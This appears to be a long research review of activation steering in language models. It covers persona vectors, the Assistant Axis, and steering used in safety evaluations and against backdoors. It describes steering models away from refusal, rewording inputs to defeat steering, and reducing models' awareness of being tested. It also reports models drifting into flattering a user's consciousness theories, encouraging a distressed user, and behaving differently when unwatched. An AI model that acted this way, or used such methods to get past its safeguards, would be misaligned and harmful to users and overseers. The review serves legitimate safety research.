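h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1. Now α is itself the relative strength, and α = 0.1 means a push one-tenth as long as the activation at every token, layer and model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used this formula to compare several kinds of vector, with α running from 0 to 1. It is still not the norm. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units, without adjusting for the model.

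### Does matching relative strength make models comparable?

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when the size of a push isn't matched to the model's activations. A push that steered Qwen3-8B changed 13 of 1,624 answers when applied at the same absolute size to Gemma-3-4B, while a random push changed 12. Scaling the push to the typical difference between categories in Gemma's own activations changed 118 answers. From the first result alone, a reader could have wrongly concluded that Gemma resisted steering or did not represent the concept in a usable way.

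*Rule vs. Consequence* instead matched two models by the ratio of the push's length to the activation's length. Coefficients of 60 in the compressed Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model both gave a ratio of about 0.14, and the effects were similar in kind. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that raw coefficients are a poor guide to relative strength when comparing them.

The two studies measured the strength of a push differently. Strength given as a fraction of the activation's length shows how far the push can turn the activation. Strength given as a multiple of the natural difference between examples with and without a trait shows whether the push goes beyond anything the model normally produces. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that handles images and text. In that model, activations had lengths of about 244 to 391, and the differences between frightening and neutral scenes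 had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation, or a relative strength of 1, would have been about seven times the natural difference, which is extreme for a setting that may sound like a neutral default.

The effect of a push doesn't grow in proportion to its size either. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of expressing joy, depression or evil followed an S-shaped curve as α increased. A model with long activation vectors can therefore seem immune when the chosen α is still on the flat first part of the curve. Testing only one α cannot distinguish this from real resistance.

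Side effects also depend on relative strength. Raj measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a higher value means that a model predicts the text less well. Perplexity rose by an average of 6.6% at settings chosen to limit losses on three other tests, and larger relative pushes generally did more damage (a rank correlation of 0.82). The size of the push did not explain the intended effects. The steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124, while random vectors of the same length moved it by almost nothing. A fair control for a persona push must also match its length. Otherwise, the control may have no effect only because it was weaker.

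### Separating angle from length

Relative strength still combines two changes, because adding a vector usually alters both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies the two changes separately for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

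They first trained probes to recognise each concept from the full activation, from the activation rescaled to length 1, or from the activation's original length alone. The probes did almost equally well with the full and rescaled activations but close to chance with length alone, so nearly all the usable information about these concepts was in the activation's direction.

They then steered each token to a chosen cosine similarity with the concept vector, either by addition or by rotation. The two methods give results that point in the same direction and differ only in length, like (5.33, 4) and (4, 3) in the toy example. At high targets, rotation often raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy more. Keeping the original length made strong steering less stable, although advocates of rotation had expected it to protect the model.

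Aparin and Gaintseva got the same result when they tested length directly. They rotated activations to a cosine similarity of 0.7, then multiplied the length of each by 0.9 to 1.2. Multiplying by 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving the length unchanged. Scores for the concept itself stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest multiplier they tried, the best value could be higher.

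It isn't clear why extra length helps. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong push within a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the activation represents. But lengthening the activation without changing its direction leaves the concept's share the same, and the next layer rescales its input anyway. The difference has to come from what later layers add, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a longer activation less. The experiments do not trace this process.

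Length mattered less for ordinary steering with one fixed α, where restoring each activation's original length after the addition made little difference to the results. A different method, which turned every activation by the same angle, also kept the length but caused much higher perplexity at strong settings. Unlike that method, a fixed α turns short activations more than long ones, so how the push is distributed across tokens also matters.

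All of this took place at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through each model. Raj's most effective layers in Llama and Mistral were between 35% and 52% of the way through, so a given angle could do more or less damage at the layers where people would normally steer those models.

### Following a curved path

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, which works poorly for concepts that a model represents along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied days, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. A "manifold" here is such a curve or its equivalent in more dimensions. The days formed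 a loop, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday.

They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave each answer. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with a correlation of 0.36 for ages.

To test whether the shape affects behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Across the four tasks, near the middle of the straight path, the combined probability of unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single answer. This is because a straight line between opposite points on a circle passes through the centre, where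 no day's activations lie. When they instead searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers, they recovered the curve.

Manifold steering is harder to apply to a personality trait than to days. Days have a known order, and each question about them has a correct answer, so points along the curve are easy to collect. Nobody has an equally clear series of examples running from slightly to extremely agreeable. The method also replaces the activation with a point on the curve, whereas adding a steering vector preserves the rest of what the activation contained. Still, the experiment gives one reason why a strong push in a straight line could produce strange behaviour even when both ends of the path are sensible.

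### Steering a few attention heads

Another way to limit damage is to steer a smaller part of the model. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their results together. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that contribute most to the vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless.

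Izawa and colleagues measured how much each head's output contributed to the difference between responses with and without the persona. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six personas, and the researchers call these style modulation heads. Qwen2.5-7B has all three in layer 20 (numbers 3, 5 and 28), while Llama-3.1-8B has them in layer 14 (numbers 24, 30 and 32). In Qwen, setting the outputs of these and other high-scoring heads to zero sharply weakened personas requested in the prompt, while doing the same to random heads did not.

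They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream and two other sites. Coefficients are not comparable between heads and the residual stream, so they measured how strongly each method could bring out or suppress a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above out of 100. Steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the average trait score within that coherence range was 60.7 with head steering and 17.8 with residual-stream steering at the end of the layer.

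The three exceptions in Llama were increases in evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For these, adding the vector to the residual stream just after attention worked better than steering the heads, scoring 56.3 against 38.5 for hallucination. It also sometimes reduced scores less on MMLU and on a test of instruction-following. From those scores, Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses involve more than style. The advantage of head steering is therefore least reliable for the traits most relevant to safety.

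Standard tests did not detect much of the loss of coherence. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. The cause may be similar to the one Bhandari and Wade found, because Izawa and colleagues steered only response tokens, and a multiple-choice answer has very few. Coherence also collapsed sooner when they pushed a normal assistant towards an extreme persona than when they suppressed a persona that the prompt had requested.

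Three heads may not be enough in other models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gemma 3's persona vectors also changed direction sharply at several depths, compared with only once in the smaller Qwen and Llama models.

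## How reliably does steering control behaviour?

Steering often moves a model's average answer in the intended direction while failing on many individual inputs. Some safety evaluations can correct for an unreliable vector, but an operator who relies on such a vector to keep a model safe cannot.

### Steering in safety evaluation

One use of steering is to estimate how often a model does something harmful that it does very rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, a judge model rated its answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, the judge rated at least one answer harmful for 74.0% of them. A judge that wrongly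 flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63% of requests, so judging errors could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because OLMo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same judge.

Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by steering the model away from refusing, which makes harmful answers common, and then correcting for the steering. They weight each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the steered one. If steering makes a harmful answer 500 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/500. Fifty such answers in a sample of 1,000 would give an estimated rate of 50 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The steering vector doesn't have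 to work well on every request, because the weights correct for its actual effect and a poor vector mainly makes the estimate noisier.

Evaluators also use steering to make a model less aware that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.5. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this method on a model they had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it recognised an evaluation. A steering vector made the model act as it would in deployment. The researchers could confirm this because they knew how the model behaved when it didn't recognise a test. Nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary model, so there is nothing to check its steered behaviour against.

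*Selectively Reducing Eval Awareness and Murder in Gemma 3* points out that if a push changes anything besides awareness, the evaluation measures a different model from the one people will use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives evidence that this happens. It covers nine ways of making an awareness vector for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Four of them came from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. Only one of these four, a contrast between fictional and real situations, worked on Kimi, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but harmfulness fell at every steering strength. A fall in harmfulness after steering is therefore weak evidence about the effect of awareness.

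Test awareness may not be a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A vector that suppresses both thoughts could raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common.

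### When the same vector helps and backfires

A steering vector can raise a model's average score for the target answer even if it lowers the score on many questions. For example, if it raises the score by 1.5 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average still rises by 0.5. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and called an input anti-steerable if the vector made the target answer less likely relative to its opposite. Later work cites their results as showing that contrastive activation addition (CAA) moves 30 to 50% of inputs the wrong way.

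In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark covering hundreds of concepts, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods tested, and fine-tuning came second. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent have since outperformed those computed by averaging, but in 2026 Heyman and Vandeputte still described steering as struggling to beat a good prompt.

Steering results are uneven partly because of the examples used to make the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences within the training pairs point in similar directions. For example, differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3) have the same average as two differences of (2, 0), but the first two have a cosine similarity of −0.38 and their average matches neither. Steering also worked better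 when the positive and negative activations were further apart. Researchers can check both properties before steering a model.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why the same push can succeed on one input and fail on another. Under this hypothesis, a concept has a central axis surrounded by sensitive and insensitive sectors.

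Small changes in wording can also affect how well steering works. Le and Le tested this with yes/no questions about six traits, including conscientiousness, in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They made steering vectors from differences of means, principal components and probes, and with a newer method that adapts the push to the input. They then used three programs to search for changes to each question that would defeat the steering while keeping the meaning close. One swapped synonyms, one altered characters and one used another language model to replace words.

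In Qwen3-14B, steering along a difference of means raised the average probability of the conscientious answer from 0.81 to 0.87. On the altered questions, the average with steering was 0.21. This figure overstates the damage to steering for two reasons. The programs that altered the questions kept searching until the probability fell below 0.3, which partly explains why every method ended at a similar value. An altered question could also mislead the model without steering.

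Le and Le therefore also compared the model with and without the vector on the same altered question. By this measure, the share of inputs that still moved the right way fell by up to 64%. This figure describes the worst changes a search could find, so ordinary typing errors should do less harm. The weakness is still serious if the vector is meant to enforce honesty or safety, because someone trying to get around it could run the same kind of search.

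The changes to the training examples also affected the choice of layer. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, a method that scores layers without steering at each one. The score is the sum of two measures, one of how well positive and negative activations separate and one of how consistently the pairs point the same way. With altered examples, the highest-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions, though a move between layers with similar scores might have little effect on steering. Some vectors made from altered examples became more robust, but LayerNavigator failed to find the layers where they worked best.

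### Sharp directions

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues traced some of these failures to a small part of the steering vector. They measured how the model's next-token probabilities respond to small changes in the vector, using a loss that is low when the desired token is likely. For refusal, the desired token was "I", as in "I can't help with that".

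The response is much more curved in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss near some point is 50a² + 0.5b², where a and b are changes along two directions. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first direction but by only 0.005 along the second, because the first is 100 times as curved. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most curved directions were between 50 and 3,727 times as curved as the least curved.

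Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and split each CAA vector into a sharp part and the rest. The sharp part made up 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10 to 22% of its length. They steered with the sharp part alone in 36 conditions, covering sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal at three layers of each model. After steering, the desired token was less likely than its opposite on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

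Azizi and colleagues describe this as a reversal in all 36 conditions, but their random vectors had rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 sharp rates are above 86%. The evidence for refusal is strong in Llama, where the rate was 100% at all three layers, and in Qwen, where it was 97 to 99%. It is weak in Mistral, where the rates of 61 to 72% are no higher than those of many random vectors.

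The results on written answers are more persuasive. Azizi and colleagues made a CAA vector to strengthen refusal in Qwen, but adding it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part of the vector removed, the rate was 88–98%. Removing the sharp part gave better results than the original vector in all 25 conditions they tested across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The refusal rates are approximate because the scoring relied mainly on keywords. For unsteered Mistral, this scoring found refusals in 12% of answers, while a judge model found them in 52%.

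A vector that lowers refusal when it should raise it might have the wrong sign. Azizi and colleagues checked this by reversing the original refusal vectors. In the four conditions where the original had backfired, the reversed vector still did 23 to 38 percentage points worse than the cleaned one. They also reversed the sharp part on its own, at a strength where it might have been expected to make the models comply. Qwen fully complied with only 2% of harmful requests and gave many incoherent answers, while Llama refused everything.

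Reversing the sign of the sharp directions did not reverse the effect, as it should have if they encoded a willingness to comply. Azizi and colleagues conclude that these directions act as noise. Later layers amplify small changes along them by amounts that vary between inputs, which could also explain why the same vector helps on one question and backfires on another. The paper still calls the sharp directions a safety vulnerability, which is reasonable if the concern is that a well-meant push could accidentally disrupt refusal. However, they do not look like a hidden switch for harmful behaviour.

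### Saying and doing

Even a vector that moves every input the right way may not change the behaviour people care about. In the October 2026 experiments on risk-taking by Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, the models answered two questionnaires and played two games used in psychology. In one, a player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further earns more but risks a loss.

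Kocielnik and colleagues compared each vector with eight random directions per model, at the same layers and strength. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average random effect.

| What the vector came from | Effects on behaviour that counted | Effects on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or Big Five traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 counted |
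| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak; the median was within the random range |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 counted |

Steering with vectors built from trait descriptions failed to change behaviour even at eight times the standard strength. One method of building these vectors averaged activations over responses the model wrote in a risk-seeking role, which is a common way to make a persona vector. After such steering, a model may describe itself as bold but still play the games as before.

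The vectors from the model's own choices had a median effect on behaviour of 42 standard deviations. But a vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other, so it may have encoded something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general taste for risk. The instructions had a similar problem, since "Flip as many cards as possible" is about quantity as well as risk. Removing twelve directions for such features of the wording reduced the instructions' effect on behaviour to 32% of its original size.

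Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that raised risk-taking in the games with one that lowered it in the questionnaires. The reported and actual risk levels then moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The games are simple, and the researchers read choices from token probabilities instead of letting the models act over a long task.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in November when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors are a practical concern because Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. The term means that someone has changed the weights to remove the refusal direction, and that person could also have added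 a backdoor.

Anthropic had reported that simple probes could detect backdoored models. Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from the six questions used for those probes, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

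Steering may still work against hidden behaviour. In models trained to misbehave when unwatched, vectors optimised on one harmless example often restored harmless choices. Those vectors were optimised to change behaviour, whereas the directions that failed in *Ghost Hunt* came from questions chosen for detection.

### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt's two experiments each challenge a part of the direction hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic set it out in 2024. In the first, one direction steered towards four tasks, which challenges "intensity as scaling", the idea that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same feature. In the second, the sum of two vectors steered towards an unrelated task, which challenges "composition as addition", the idea that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors.

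The first experiment is a counterexample to the idea that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of its feature. One of its four tasks was to write in a negative tone about an ordinary subject, such as a weekly trip to the corner shop. If the idea were right, larger coefficients would have changed only how negative the writing was, but they switched the model to another task. The second experiment is a counterexample to the idea that adding vectors combines their features.

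A few simple neurons can make a behaviour appear at one steering strength and disappear at a higher one. Let x be the activation's component along the direction, and suppose three neurons compute max(0, x − 1), max(0, x − 2) and max(0, x − 3). A later layer adds the first, subtracts twice the second and adds the third. The result is 0 when x = 1, rises to 1 when x = 2, and is 0 again for x ≥ 3. A behaviour that depends on this result would appear at a coefficient near 2 and disappear at 3, and another behaviour could appear at 4 or 5.

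A vector's effect at one strength therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect at twice that strength. But Hewitt's experiments are weaker evidence about whether models use directions for particular concepts. A steering vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, and Hewitt's search had to meet only four targets, so finding such a vector is little evidence of how many vectors behave this way.

One result suggests that an ordinary difference of means can also behave non-linearly. In the models trained to misbehave when unwatched, adding and subtracting a CAA vector both led to harmful choices, whereas adding and subtracting a linear direction should have opposite effects. However, Braun and colleagues found that consistent pairs make better vectors, as one would expect if some behaviours have a stable direction and others don't.

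Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested the hypothesis on a much larger scale, with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model. If a steering vector represents a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should recover the feature for that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. This doesn't establish that the vectors fail to represent the concepts, because SAEs give a misleading breakdown of steering vectors even when the vectors work. The problem could also be the choice of matching features.

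### Damage that short tests miss

Strong pushes make text incoherent partly because errors build up. An odd word early in an answer affects everything after it, and the steering vector, if still active, also pushes every later token.

Azizi and colleagues measured how this builds up by comparing the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at each position in an answer. With a CAA vector at a coefficient of 3, the gap in Qwen roughly doubled over the answer. In Mistral it grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens, or 2.5-fold after they removed the sharp part.

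A multiple-choice test usually scores only the first token of the answer, before most of this damage has built up. The model also only has to rank a few letters, so it can choose correctly even when it can't write a sensible paragraph. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers in their backdoored models. Izawa and colleagues had earlier found the same with personas.

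The strength at which text breaks down also depends on the direction. In *Selectively Reducing Eval Awareness and Murder in Gemma 3*, the 27-billion-parameter model's text broke down under steering against SAE features for an intention to murder, but not under steering against features for test awareness. No strength of steering against the murder features brought the murder rate close to zero while keeping the answers intact. The post mentions similar experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which the text broke down much less, but two models with different SAEs are too few to show that size was the reason.

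*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned in 2024 that many steering papers either didn't measure such damage or underestimated it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking perplexity on high-quality text. Neither check replaces reading long answers from the steered model, because perplexity on existing text misses errors that build up as the model writes.

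## What is a persona direction, and what moves a model along it?

A persona direction is a direction in activation space associated with a character, role or personality trait of the model. Researchers usually find one by having the model write answers in and out of character and comparing its average activations in the two cases. Steering, role-play prompts, some kinds of conversation and further training all move a model along such a direction, so these directions matter even to people who never edit a model's activations.

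### From a trait description to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding what they called persona vectors. It needs only the name of a trait and a description of it in ordinary language, because language models do most of the work:

1. One model reads the description and writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
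2. The same model writes questions whose answers could reveal the trait.
3. The model under study answers the questions under each prompt.
4. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep the answers that match their prompts, usually with a cut-off of 50.
5. They record the activations for each answer they kept and average them over its tokens.
6. At each layer, they subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

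The result is another difference of means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this method to 53 traits, using 40 questions per trait.

The method needs few enough resources for small projects to use it. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of prompts for each trait, and a small Llama model produced 400 answers. A model from a different company judged the answers, to reduce the risk of bias from having Haiku both write the prompts and judge the results.

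A safety-trained model may ignore an instruction to be evil, and without the judge's filter, its refusals would enter the "evil" average. But filtering can also leave the two sets of answers covering different topics. If the model refuses to act evil only on questions about weapons, the remaining evil answers will rarely mention weapons, and the vector will partly encode that topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 for altruism and the other scores below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds a coherence score, so garbled answers don't count as examples of a trait.

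Even with matched questions, the two sets of answers contain different words. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed this difference by having a Qwen model write each answer once and then read it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activations while reading it came from the description of the speaker.

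Researchers still need to test whether a persona vector changes behaviour. In the risk-taking experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors derived from answers written in a risk-seeking role changed how models described themselves but not how they played the games.

### A map of 275 characters

Chen and colleagues studied one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked how a model's possible characters relate to one another, and where its usual assistant character sits among them. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

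With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A diplomatic character should answer this differently from an abrasive one.

A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial answers separately, and kept any group with at least ten answers. A single role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

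Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors. That is few for a space with thousands of dimensions, but these components describe only the differences between role averages. In 18,777 ordinary chat answers, the persona components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the remaining variance probably reflected the content and grammar of the answers.

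The largest component was similar in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92. One end had characters such as bards and ghosts, and the other had evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The smaller components were harder to interpret and varied more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component seemed to run from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles such as bartender to systematic ones such as theorist.

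Lu and colleagues then located the model's default assistant on this map. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the largest component and at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine they checked. The main difference between characters was therefore roughly how much they resembled the assistant.

### The Assistant Axis

To measure that difference directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

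a = d − (1/n) Σ r

where d is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and r stands for each of the n vectors from fully played roles. For example, suppose the default assistant is at (5, 1) and two characters are at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The characters average (1, 1), so the axis is (4, 0). It separates the assistant from both characters but ignores the second coordinate, which separates them from each other.

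The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the largest component at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the axis rather than the largest component for new models, because the component might represent something else. In Qwen, traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible pointed towards the assistant end, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic pointed away from it.

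An axis made from English answers is only partly valid for other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, made a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The other axes' cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise doesn't explain the gap, because the axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621 even though it is common on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese.

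Yoo and colleagues also found that the model's default answers sat further from the assistant end of the English axis in languages with less text. This might mean the assistant character is weaker in those languages. However, changing the language alters activations in many other ways, so position on an English axis is an uncertain measure of character in a language such as Swahili.

### The axis before assistant training

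Gemma 2 27B is available as a base model, which has only had pretraining, and as a finished chat model. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-play answers through the base model and found almost the same components. This shows that the base model distinguished the characters in a similar way, but since it didn't write the answers, the result doesn't show that it would have played the characters itself.

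Steering gave more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the activations of their base versions. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

Steering the base models towards the assistant end made their self-descriptions more likely to include supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and agreeable traits, such as friendly and helpful. The models mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. Gemma also became less likely to describe itself as outgoing or anxious, and Llama became less likely to describe itself as creative or curious.

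The direction therefore had a meaning before the model was trained to be an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training, which includes safety training, mainly built the assistant from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, then added features such as being an AI. The model presumably retains many of the mechanisms for playing other characters.

### Claiming to be someone else

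Lu and colleagues next pushed the chat models away from the assistant end. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, a model would usually take on the role but still call itself a language model. They asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" while steering at a middle layer, and scaled the push to the average activation length at that layer.

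All three models became more likely to claim another identity. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Llama adopted new identities most often, and about half of them were human.

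With stronger pushes, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This style may come from the characters at the far end of the axis, which include ghosts and bards. It may also come from the push itself, because moving activations outside their normal range can produce strange text regardless of the characters.

### Drift in conversation

The same movement can occur without steering. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and the philosophy of AI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 took turns playing the user, working from a short backstory and a topic. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each area, with no system prompt for the model under study.

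During coding and writing, the models stayed close to their usual position on the axis. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well away from the assistant end, a change that Lu and colleagues call persona drift. All three models drifted, whichever model played the user. They were farthest from the assistant end after messages such as emotional disclosures, demands to know what being a model feels like, complaints that the model was hedging, and requests to write in a particular voice. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept the models near the assistant end.

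Much of the model's "drift" followed the user's latest message, although the word suggests a gradual slide. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because neighbouring messages in a conversation tend to be alike and leave little change to predict. Neither figure rules out an effect from earlier turns.

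In some long conversations, models gave worse responses as they moved along a persona direction. Qwen first hedged when a simulated user suggested that it was conscious. As the user kept insisting, it started to confirm the user's theories, even after hearing that the user's family was worried. Llama encouraged a distressed simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. These individual examples can't show how often such failures occur.

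### Does distance from the assistant predict harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question, and recorded its position on the Assistant Axis. In the second, they gave it a harmful request. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests.

Models further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position can account for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harmfulness (the square of the correlation). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it varied in how harmful they were. For example, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

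The correlation doesn't show that distance causes harm, because a role prompt both changes a model's position and describes a character who may be willing to help with a crime. Steering is a better test of cause because it changes the position without assigning a role. Steering away from the assistant did slightly increase harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The roles in the two-turn test also came from explicit instructions, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has drifted during an emotional conversation.

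### Real coding sessions

Models look less stable during coding in *ContextEcho*, by Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), which uses 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Ding and colleagues copied each session at several points, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked it a short personal question. A model might say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging.

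Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one long session and compared their replies with those given after meaningless text of the same length. A judge model scored how assistant-like each reply was, from 0 to 3. Most models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session. The drop usually appeared early in the session and did not keep growing. Text from unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect, so the drop did not depend on the history of a particular project.

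The average size of the shift is uncertain for Claude Sonnet 5. Across all 57 sessions, its score fell by an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from a fall of 0.166 to a rise of 0.116. The result was clearer for Qwen 3 32B. Its score fell by an average of 0.469 points, and it became less assistant-like in every session.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models answered coding questions, which tend to keep them near the assistant end. Ding and colleagues changed the subject and scored the text of the reply. A model that says Python is its favourite language has changed its tone and stated preference, but this does not make it unsafe. The scores also may not reflect position on the Assistant Axis, since moving Qwen back along it did not make its replies more assistant-like.

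### Fine-tuning can change the default character

Fine-tuning can change a model's character beyond a single conversation. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets made to produce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. The increase in each trait correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had moved along that trait's persona vector. One dataset contained only maths problems with wrong answers, yet training on it increased all three traits.

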